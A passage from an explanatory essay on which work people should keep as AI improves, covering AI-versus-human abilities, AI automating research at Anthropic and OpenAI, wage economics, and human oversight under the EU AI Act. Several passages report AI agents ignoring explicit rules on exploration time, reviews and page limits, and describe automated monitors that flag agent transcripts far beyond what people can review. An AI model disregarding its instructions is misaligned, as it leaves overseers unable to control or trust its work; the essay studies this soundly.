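Most of the table's evidence on the last four abilities comes from Anthropic's June essay and Kirgis's experiment. The evidence on faint signals comes from colonoscopy, and the main figure on patterns comes from *Our latest work*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI. Each entry begins with its kind of evidence.

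| Ability | For machines | For people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting faint signals | Trials: software that marks growths raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points | Trial: experienced Norwegian doctors found no more with it |
| Perceiving patterns | Test: US adults recognize images from recent AI generators 54% of the time, close to chance | Older test: people classified pictures of birds better than software, 81% to 73% |
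| Improvising | Work: Claude found the cause of mass crashes in two hours, a job of two to three days | Trial project: agents gave up their boldest aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed approach |
| Storing and recalling information | Work: Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer thought would take a person four years | Trial project: agents drew only shallowly on earlier research |
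| Reasoning inductively | Trial project: agents closed 97% of a performance gap, and two researchers 23% | Trial project: conclusions did not follow from the evidence |
| Exercising judgment | Test: Claude's next step beat a researcher's in 64% of selected cases | Trial project: agents misjudged when they had answered the question |

The colonoscopy trials suggest that software catches growths that many doctors miss, but not that it beats a doctor, since it never worked alone.

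The figure on images measures how well people recognize generated pictures. US adults recognized pictures from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator, about 71 percent of the time, so the drop to 54 percent came from better generators. These programs have evidently learned much of what people use to recognize a photograph. The figure doesn't show whether software can recognize the fakes any better.

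Machines can clearly store more information than people. The 1951 statement also covers recalling relevant information when it is needed, and whether people or machines do this better is still contested. To make its 800 fixes, Claude had to work through a lot of unfamiliar code, which the engineer in charge thought people find hard to keep in their heads. But Kirgis's agents could search the whole web and made little use of the research relevant to their question.

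The two results on induction seem to conflict, since both involved AI agents doing research on AI, though the tasks differed. In one experiment, the agents beat two researchers on the problem of how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. The score ran from what the weak supervisor could do alone to what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. The researchers spent about a week on the problem, while the agents used 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents could try an idea, read the score and adjust. Anthropic concedes that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Kirgis's agents had no score to improve and had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Stanford HAI also found that experiments had so far confirmed few AI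 discoveries.

To test judgment, Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a colleague had taken a wrong turn. They showed AI models each session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answer with the colleague's choice. The best model won 51 percent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. With 129 cases, a gain of 13 points is about twice the standard error, so it is probably real. But the models were compared only with choices already known to be bad, and the April model's suggestion still did not beat the colleague's in roughly 46 cases. Anthropic says that this is not a like-for-like comparison of human and machine judgment.

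Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the most open-ended tasks its staff assigned in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded. This figure bears on improvisation more broadly than the crash Claude diagnosed in two hours, which is one case that the company chose to publish. By contrast, when reviewers criticized the design of their research, Kirgis's agents added caveats to their findings and carried on. Those agents did worst on judgment and on improvisation in the 1951 sense, which is finding another way when the usual one fails.

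The list's five judgments in favor of machines mostly still hold, but AI agents are less consistent at routine tasks than ordinary programs. Kirgis's agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to ask for reviews and how long the paper could be. A conventional program would have applied a page limit every time. Designers can't assume that an AI agent combines the old strengths of machines with some of those once reserved for people.

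### AI research, where the line moved fastest

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent, and by September more than 90 percent, according to the company's stock market filing, as reported in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The filing also describes engineers spending more time directing and reviewing.

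Code is only part of research. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the August work was at AL5 and more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated without leading on at least 64 percent.

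The index depends on Anthropic's own models, which rated the work from internal messages and documents. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a small improvement could also have moved them all across the threshold and made the share jump. The rise is still too large to dismiss, but it does not mean that Claude became 26 times as capable in six months.

OpenAI described a similar division of labor that month. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. Over the previous six months, though, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone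 four to eight hours. The two claims are compatible, since the definition of the intern includes human direction and the six months include older models. But the system probably can't be relied on to work alone for several days.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. The company measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes. This exaggerates the gap between planning and other work, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the code for the project takes thousands of lines.

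Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are less reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people at Anthropic, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest model as without AI, but the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, its framing, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

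METR later examined Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI, and that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence before publication, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than usual. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

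In informal polls that October, some employees put their own speedup as high as twelve times. A twelvefold gain for a person is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a project's time goes to work that AI makes twelve times faster, and the other half goes to deciding what to try and waiting for results. The project then takes 54 percent of its former time, so it goes about 1.85 times as fast. The half that AI did not speed up now takes up 92 percent of the project's time.

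### From doing to checking to choosing goals

People at these companies have moved from writing code to reviewing it, and in its June essay Anthropic expects them to move on to choosing which problems matter. On this view, people gradually hand over lower-level work and move to higher-level work.

Setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10 percent of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the next spring, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which reports a study Anthropic made of its own workforce. Agents spent about 80 percent of session time waiting for a person. A Russian report on the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could take more than half the working week. If such a team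 doubled its output, reading it all would take more than a full working week.

Checking has therefore begun to move to machines too, before people have finished handing over the work itself. An automated reviewer reads each proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Another system monitors for dangerous behavior and flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of them.

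Outside software, people have not always moved to higher-level work as machines took over tasks. The SAGE operators who read out steering figures, the Cornfield staff who followed Illiac's commands and the doctors who guide the camera in a colonoscopy all kept lower-level work than the machine's, because the equipment to replace them was missing, unreliable or too expensive. The move to higher-level work is clearest where the whole job happens on a computer, as in programming and much of AI research.

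Whether someone can score the result explains more of these moves than how high a task ranks. Agents beat researchers when each attempt had a score, but failed when the agents had to decide what a good answer was. Stanford HAI reports the largest productivity gains from AI in structured work whose output is easy to monitor, including gains of 14 to 15 percent in customer support and 26 percent in software development. Much of the AI research that people still do is hard to score quickly, such as judging whether a question is worth months of work.

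Anthropic calls research taste and judgment an area of human "comparative advantage, for now". The essay's evidence is that people still do these things better, which is an absolute advantage and would disappear if the models caught up. Anthropic says it does not know whether they will. It thinks taste may be one more ability at which AI fails for a time and then succeeds, but also that today's training methods may never produce it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's finding by saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions" to training models on its own, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

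Nothing in this record shows a final limit on what machines can do. Earlier limits, such as the one the 1951 group set on induction, described the machines of the day, and even Licklider reserved the choice of goals for people only in the early years. Choosing a research problem is a choice of goal, but it also serves a larger aim, such as a better model. A company can score the choice afterward by whether the project served that aim, and once it has enough scored projects, it can train a machine on them. Nobody can score the largest aims this way, because any score would already assume an answer to what the company ought to want. Comparing the abilities of people and machines therefore cannot settle who should choose those aims.

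## Whether people keep a role when machines are better at everything

People could still have a comparative advantage, in the economist's sense, even if models caught up with them in research taste. Some writers on economics therefore argue that people could keep working, and earn well, even if machines became better at everything.

### Scarce machine time

The economics writer Noah Smith set out one version of this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), which started a long dispute. He imagines a future in which AI does every task better than people.

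In his example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor can produce $200 in the appointment. The AI is five times as productive as the doctor, but using it for the appointment gives up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the human doctor should see the patient.

Critics replied that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answered that cheaper AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, so the cost of diverting it from those uses keeps rising. In his 2026 repost of the essay, Smith stresses a condition that many readers had missed: the argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or laws restricting data centers. A shortage of a resource that both need does not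 protect people. Horses could still pull things after motor vehicles arrived, but they took up city land and human care that had become more valuable elsewhere. Smith thinks the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy in the same way, though he expects governments to stop them before people starve.

### When machines do only part of the job

People can also gain while machines take over some of their tasks, because the tasks in a job often depend on one another. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, notes that nobody wants a cook who follows only most of the steps in a recipe. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. They conclude that automating some tasks can raise workers' income, and that forecasts that add up the tasks AI could do will overstate job losses.

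Suppose a lawyer spends half her day reviewing documents and half planning strategy. The quality of each task equals the share of the day she gives it, and the value of her day is the two qualities multiplied together, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over the reviewing at the same quality of 0.5, she can plan strategy all day, and the value doubles to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, even though the machine reviews no better than she did. If nobody else can plan the strategy, she can ask for a large part of the gain.

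The lawyer's work is worth most just before the machine can do her last remaining task. Once the machine learns to plan strategy at a quality of 0.95, the firm can get 0.475 without her, so she adds only 0.025.

Even before that point, workers in an automated occupation may not gain as a group. For them to gain, Gans (2026) notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the cheaper or better service has to attract enough new customers. His example is bank tellers, whose work was reorganized while demand grew after cash machines spread, and he cites David Autor's 2015 history of workplace automation. Gans also draws on work by Autor and Neil Thompson on how the effect on workers depends on which tasks disappear. If software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, and there may be fewer clerks, earning more. If it does the most expert part of a job, more people can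 do the rest, and they may earn less.

### What an hour of human work is worth

Once machines are better at every task, no bottleneck remains for people to relieve, and they have work only if machine time is scarce. In the radar room, a machine could identify ten aircraft in an hour and a person five, so a person who spends an hour identifying aircraft frees half an hour of machine time. An hour of tracking would free only six minutes. An employer who can rent another machine will pay the person at most half the price of a machine-hour for each hour of identifying aircraft, minus the cost of briefing and checking them.

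highest hourly pay = price of a machine-hour × (machine-hours the person frees − machine-hours spent briefing and checking)

| Price of a machine-hour | No briefing or checking | 15 minutes of it | 30 minutes of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $40 | $20 | $10 | $0 |
| $10 | $5 | $2.50 | $0 |
| $1 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0 |

The person keeps the comparative advantage in identifying aircraft in every one of these cases. The last column is plausible because the machine takes six minutes to identify an aircraft, so checking the person's five answers by doing the work again would use the whole half hour. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the concept rests on simplifying assumptions that break down with strong AI. The simple examples assume that briefing and checking take none of the machine's time, which is probably not a safe assumption.

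Smith and his critics therefore disagree mainly about the price of machine time. In his medical example, one fifth of the computing power could do the doctor's hour of work. If all of the computing power costs $2,000, that fifth costs $400, more than the $200 her work is worth, so competition from AI does not limit her pay. If companies build enough data centers that the next-best use of the computing power is worth only $500, the fifth costs $100, and she can't charge more than that. Smith is right that computing will always be finite, but a finite supply can still be cheap. If firms can keep building machines at a steady cost, the price of machine time can't stay far above that cost for long.

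*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a forum essay, makes the related point that comparative advantage doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. People have a role as long as machine time is scarce and managing them takes fewer resources than their work saves. They have a well-paid role only if machine time is also expensive. A role can pay well while adding little to total capacity. If a control center with 1,000 machines lost the person who identifies aircraft, machines would need half a machine-hour each hour to do that work, or 0.05 percent of capacity.

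### Wages as machines take over the last tasks

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens to wages as machines learn to do a growing share of all work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. They assume that work consists of very small tasks that never change, that the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and that a machine able to do a task does it exactly as well as a person. If the wage before automation is 1 and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5, their formulas reduce to these:

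output per worker = 1 ÷ [s² ÷ K + (1 − s)²]

wage = (output per worker)² × (1 − s)²

In these results, s is the share of tasks that machines can do, and K is the amount of machinery per worker, held at 10.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

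Wages rise at first because people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, and plentiful machine output makes those tasks more valuable. Later, too many people compete for the few that remain. Once machines can do about 91 percent of tasks, some people go back to work that machines also do and are paid only as much as a machine doing the same work. The wage is then back where it started, although output is eleven times higher and 9 percent of tasks still require a person.

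Wages fall later when there is more machinery. With 100 units of machinery per worker instead of 10, wages do not reach their lowest level until machines can do 99 percent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment adds machinery compared with how fast automation spreads. With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose for their simulations, wages rise forever if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18 percent a year. This requires an endless supply of ever harder tasks. If the supply runs out, wages collapse no matter how much people save.

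When Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within 20 years, wages grew slightly and then collapsed before automation was complete. When automation took five years, wages collapsed after about three. In another simulation, machines quickly took over many tasks but a long tail of tasks remained, and wages collapsed, then started to recover around the ninth year. Korinek and Suh also found that a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, eventually lowers wages even if the supply of tasks is endless. Automating research raises wages because technology then improves faster. They did not combine the two effects, so the model does not predict which would be larger.

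The model's most debatable assumption is that new jobs only recombine old tasks. This makes sense if a task means a basic operation of the brain, but nobody has a list of these operations or knows how hard the hardest are. The outcome depends on the shape of the tail of the task-difficulty distribution, which is the part of the model with the least evidence.

### Which work people would keep

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale University, who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, that computing power grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. He divides work into *bottlenecks*, which have to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, which does not. Producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. He suggests that supplementary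 work might include hospitality, crafts, customer support and the work of academic economists.

Restrepo concludes that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or beside people. The radar room example shows why this does not contradict comparative advantage. If people do all the identifying and machines only track, adding machines can increase the number of tracked aircraft a hundredfold while the number identified stays the same. A controller can do little with thousands of unidentified aircraft, so some machines have to identify aircraft too. People can go on identifying, but they now do the same job as the machines, and their pay depends on how much machine time they save.

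His formula for pay generalizes the half-hour calculation. A person earns at most the cost of the computing needed to replicate their work, based on whichever of their tasks needs the most computing. Workers who do supplementary jobs earn less than this limit, since otherwise owners would automate those jobs too. As computing power grows, labor's share of income falls toward zero.

That limit may be a long way off. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those estimates, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. The comparison is crude, because an AI system may need more or fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

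Wages do not necessarily fall when workers' share of income does. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy were also scarce, the zone would have to compete with AI for them. In a published response titled *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers much less assured. They note that real economies would start from partial automation, where some workers already earn extra for skills that machines lack, and that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to keep wages below what workers produce.

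Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing will grow as smoothly as Restrepo assumes, because chips are improving more slowly than they used to. They cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Expensive computing would delay Restrepo's final state and prolong the conditions Smith relies on.

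### Services people want from people

The limit on pay assumes that buyers care only about the result. Thompson and colleagues give athletes as a counterexample, because people watch sport for human struggle and achievement, which computing can't supply. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs, such as priest and judge, that a society keeps for people although machines could do them. If there are enough such jobs, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible.

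Restrepo doubts that the preference for a person would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Medicine supports his argument because patients mostly want to get well. The argument is weaker for a concert or a football match, where the performer is part of what people pay for, and he expects people to keep doing live performance and hospitality work.

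How much workers earn from this demand depends on the share of income people spend on it. In a hypothetical economy that AI has made ten times richer, if people spend a tenth of their income on services they want only from other people, the workers who provide those services earn as much in total as the whole economy used to produce, however cheap machines become. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people shift their spending toward health care, entertainment and education as they get richer, which could raise that share. But people now buy most of these services for the result, so some of that spending could go to machines. The owners of the machines would also have much of the income, so workers would depend on what those owners chose to buy.

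### Employment in 2025 and 2026

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for effects of AI on jobs in payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They found no widespread job losses through June 2026. Employment in the 20 percent of occupations most exposed to AI had grown about 4 percent since November 2022, compared with 6 percent overall.

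Young workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them work.

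The cause is in dispute. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms or adjust for remote work. They call their findings descriptive and acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller effect. They also note that their main sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and has relatively many large firms and exposed occupations. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that other researchers found similar declines in hiring of young people in the United States and Britain from 2022. This makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one payroll company's data, but it does not separate the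 effect of AI from the effects of other changes that year.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, these figures could not show whether people will keep a role in the long run. They come from a period when machines were not better at everything, and Korinek and Suh's model allows wages to rise for a long time before they collapse. In the table, the wage is 3.3 when machines can do half of all tasks and 3.7 when they can do 80 percent, but it is rising in the first case and falling in the second. An economist could not tell from the wage alone whether it had peaked. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilize or reverse.

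Pay that followed the price of computing would be a more informative sign. As machine time gets cheaper, people whose work machines can replace earn less, while people who do tasks machines cannot do usually earn more. So far, employment has adjusted rather than base pay. But employers often stop hiring before they cut wages, so steady pay is weak evidence that machines have not begun to limit it.

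## Keeping a person in charge for reasons other than ability

A surgeon needs a patient's consent before an ordinary operation. A program with enough medical records might predict better than the patient whether she will be glad a year later that she had the operation, but even an accurate prediction can't replace her consent. The decision is hers because it concerns her body, even if she makes it badly.

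*Allocation by responsibility* means giving a function to a person because someone must consent to it, answer for it or be able to stop it, regardless of whether a person or a machine would perform it better. These reasons can require different people. Consent has to come from whoever the decision affects, and an emergency stop needs somebody close enough to act in time. Whoever had control over a result should answer for it, and that may be a manager who was not present.

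In her 1983 paper, Bainbridge predicted that automated systems would always involve people, because efficiency is not the only criterion. Automating some parts of a process might cost more than the product justifies, and "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". Cheaper machines would weaken the first reason, but the second would hold even if the machine were free and better than any operator. Bainbridge offered no evidence about the public, and the same paper called monitoring a superior machine an impossible task. If she was right on both points, meeting the public's demand means giving people a job they cannot do well.

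### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, made a version of this demand law. The systems it classes as "high-risk" include software that identifies people by their faces, selects job applicants or assists judges. Article 14 requires suppliers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can do five things. The table paraphrases them from the European Commission's *Article 14* page and a reprint by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. The recruiter is an invented example.

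| The overseer must be able to ... | Ability this presumes | A recruiter overseeing a hiring tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | knowledge of how it fails, and steady attention | knows that it underrates people with career breaks, and notices when it starts rejecting everyone from one school |
| remain aware of automation bias | noticing one's own deference | realizes that she has stopped reading the rejected applications |
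| interpret the output correctly | knowing what the output measures | knows that a score of 80 is a ranking, not an 80 percent chance of success |
| disregard, override or reverse the output | telling wrong outputs from right ones | interviews an applicant whom the tool rejected |
| intervene, or stop the system safely | recognizing trouble in time | switches the tool off and sorts applications by hand |

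Article 14 requires only awareness of automation bias, and a recruiter can be aware of it and still follow the score. Overriding the tool takes the most ability. A recruiter who is less accurate than the tool improves on it only if she overrides its wrong answers much more often than its right ones. Stopping the tool takes less ability, because she has to see only that something is wrong, not which decisions are wrong. But the process must also be safe to stop, which is true of hiring but not of flying an aircraft.

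*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) lists the requirements that accompany Article 14 of the EU AI Act, including risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. The EU therefore made the overseer one of several safeguards.

As of October 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the dates.

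| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Sensitive uses listed in the act, such as hiring and justice | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that certain EU product safety laws already cover | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that a private firm bought in November 2027 and never altered much might never have to comply. The amendment also relaxed a separate duty on staff training. Organizations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

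### Oversight that people cannot perform

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None requires an agency to test, before using an algorithm, whether people can oversee it.

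Green argues that all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a restriction on purely automatic decisions by having a clerk approve each result. Officials who use their discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk prediction software, mainly to detain people it recommended releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Several of the documents recommend explaining the software's outputs to overseers, but in experiments explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

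Some evidence favors human oversight. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, pairs of people and machines did well where the person was the better of the two. These results support Green's rule of assuming that oversight does not work in a given setting until somebody has shown that it does.

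Green's other objection is that a rule requiring oversight makes a poor tool look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to consult a score unless it may change a sentence, and if it may, the court had to decide whether the program was good enough. It avoided that question by relying on the judge's discretion.

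Green adds that even perfect overseers would legitimize unjust tools, because their presence would make it harder to argue against using the tools at all. This argument would count against any safeguard that worked, so it is better understood as an objection to particular tools, such as face recognition by police.

Some European guidance treats a decision as automatic if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. Green thinks this test gives false comfort, and a simple example supports him. If a machine gets 99 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and the reviewer overrides five, at least four of the overrides are mistakes. A good reviewer of an accurate machine agrees with it nearly all the time, so regulators cannot tell from the rate of agreement whether the reviewer considered the cases.

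### Blame without control

An overseer with little control over a system may still take the blame when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline blamed it mainly on human error. Operators had cut back the emergency cooling water, and a worker had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. But the plant's managers had made workers cut corners on the tests to save time and money, and had ignored persistent trouble with the filters that clogged that night. Nothing in the control room showed that the valves were closed.

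Aviation rules put pilots in a similar position. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot gets that time and the takeover still goes wrong, officially only the pilot can have failed.

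In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The city's police chief told a journalist that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Video showed the driver glancing down just before the crash, so there was some basis for blaming her. Investigators later found that the software had misidentified the victim and that Uber had disabled the car's original automatic braking in self-driving mode, a decision in which the driver had no part.

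Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents because of a software error its operators could not see. By the time the press reported the accidents, nearly two years after the first, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish therefore expects misplaced blame mainly soon after well-publicized accidents. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea and studied public perceptions rather than court judgments, so they do not show how common misplaced blame is.

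Elish still thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society. But "human error" usually means an operator's error, although errors by designers and managers are human errors too. Assigning work by responsibility goes wrong when one person has to answer for a result that someone else controls.

### What an overseer can do without raising accuracy

Defenders of oversight can reply that correcting the machine is only one of the overseer's purposes. Suppose a welfare office's software decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 2 percent of them wrong. A reviewer checks 200 randomly chosen claims against the original documents. On average, he will find four of the month's 200 errors. Correcting them raises accuracy from 98 percent to 98.04 percent, too little for anyone to notice.

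But he can discover that the software has a fault. The chance that his sample contains at least one error is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98 percent

Even if he recognizes only one error in three, the chance that he finds at least one is about 74 percent. This is probably the strongest reply to Green, because a reviewer who misses most errors can still uncover a widespread fault. He may also flag some correct decisions, so the office has to follow up on what he finds. Random checks may also deter suppliers from carelessness, as tax audits deter evasion, if a failed check has consequences.

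Appeals let the person affected supply information the software never had, such as a hospital letter explaining a missed appointment. Twelve of the laws in Green's survey give people a right to human review after an automatic decision. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or means to use this right, and that the harm continues while they wait. An agency could reduce both problems by telling people about the right with every refusal and continuing payments until the review is over.

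According to the argument from dignity, a claimant deserves a hearing from a person even when the software would have decided correctly. Green cites studies in which people thought decisions by algorithms less fair than decisions by people and found it dehumanizing to be evaluated by an algorithm. He also cites the philosophical argument that justice for an individual requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context. A clerk who approves a refusal every few seconds gives nobody a hearing, so the argument supports human review only when the reviewer actually considers the case.

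Giving people the final decision for these reasons can make decisions less accurate, and the extra errors affect particular people. A society may reasonably accept those errors, but it should measure them first.

### Time, information, skill and authority

According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide for companies, Article 26(2) of the act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. The guide's summary leaves out time, which may be harder to provide than the other three.

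If a reviewer needs ten minutes to consider a refused claim, he can get through 48 in an eight-hour day. If the software sends him 400 a day, he has 72 seconds for each. The office would learn more by having him examine 48 chosen at random, but nobody would then look at the other 352, which might break a rule against purely automatic decisions. Such a rule gives the office a reason to have him sign all 400. European data protection regulators have tried to prevent this by saying that a token gesture does not count as human involvement.

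Two studies from 2026 suggest that a human check can weaken quickly when the people doing it lack time or attention. At the software company where each reviewer's load doubled, far more code changes went unreviewed, and Anthropic's testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after they had answered many requests. Neither study involved officials who make decisions about people's lives, and those officials may take more care.

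Overseers also need information other than the machine's answer. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. This takes longer than approving an answer, but it gives overseers some of the practice that maintains their skill.

Authority means being able to overrule or stop the system without asking permission or risking punishment. Some American agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. These rules leave a useful record, but they also make it more work to overrule the machine than to agree with it.

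Green wants agencies to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it. They would test it with volunteers, then with the officials who would do the job, and keep measuring how well it works once it was in use. They would also have to justify the algorithm publicly and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. Green's proposal would also partly address Elish's complaint, because the leaders who chose the tool would be accountable for it. People would still need a way to appeal, since a council cannot hear every claimant.

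### A choice that people can reverse

A role based on ability lasts only until machines catch up or machine time becomes cheap. A role based on responsibility can outlast better software, but people can still decide to end it. EU lawmakers postponed Article 14, on human oversight, less than two years after the AI Act came into force. Anthropic's programming agent used to ask for approvals for the sake of consent as well as safety, but people's poor record at catching dangerous commands was a reason to drop them.

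Keeping a person in charge also loses more correct answers as machines improve. The person who randomly overrode a 90 percent accurate machine in half of their disagreements lost five correct answers in 100. With a 99 percent accurate machine, he would lose 9.5. Restrepo's doubt that parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor applies here too. The public Bainbridge had in mind might accept a system with no human component after enough years without an accident.

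Consent is probably the most secure of the three reasons, because a better prediction of what the patient wants is still not her agreement. The power to stop a system is less secure. Machines can detect most faults faster than people, so a person keeps that power only if a society wants people to have the last word. Somebody will still have to answer for results, but a company can do that through its directors and insurers without an operator at the screen.

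A person can also remain in charge in name only. The reviewer with 72 seconds per claim still has his title and may take the blame. An inspector can easily confirm that he signed every refusal, but would have to measure how long he spent on each claim to find out whether he had time to consider it.
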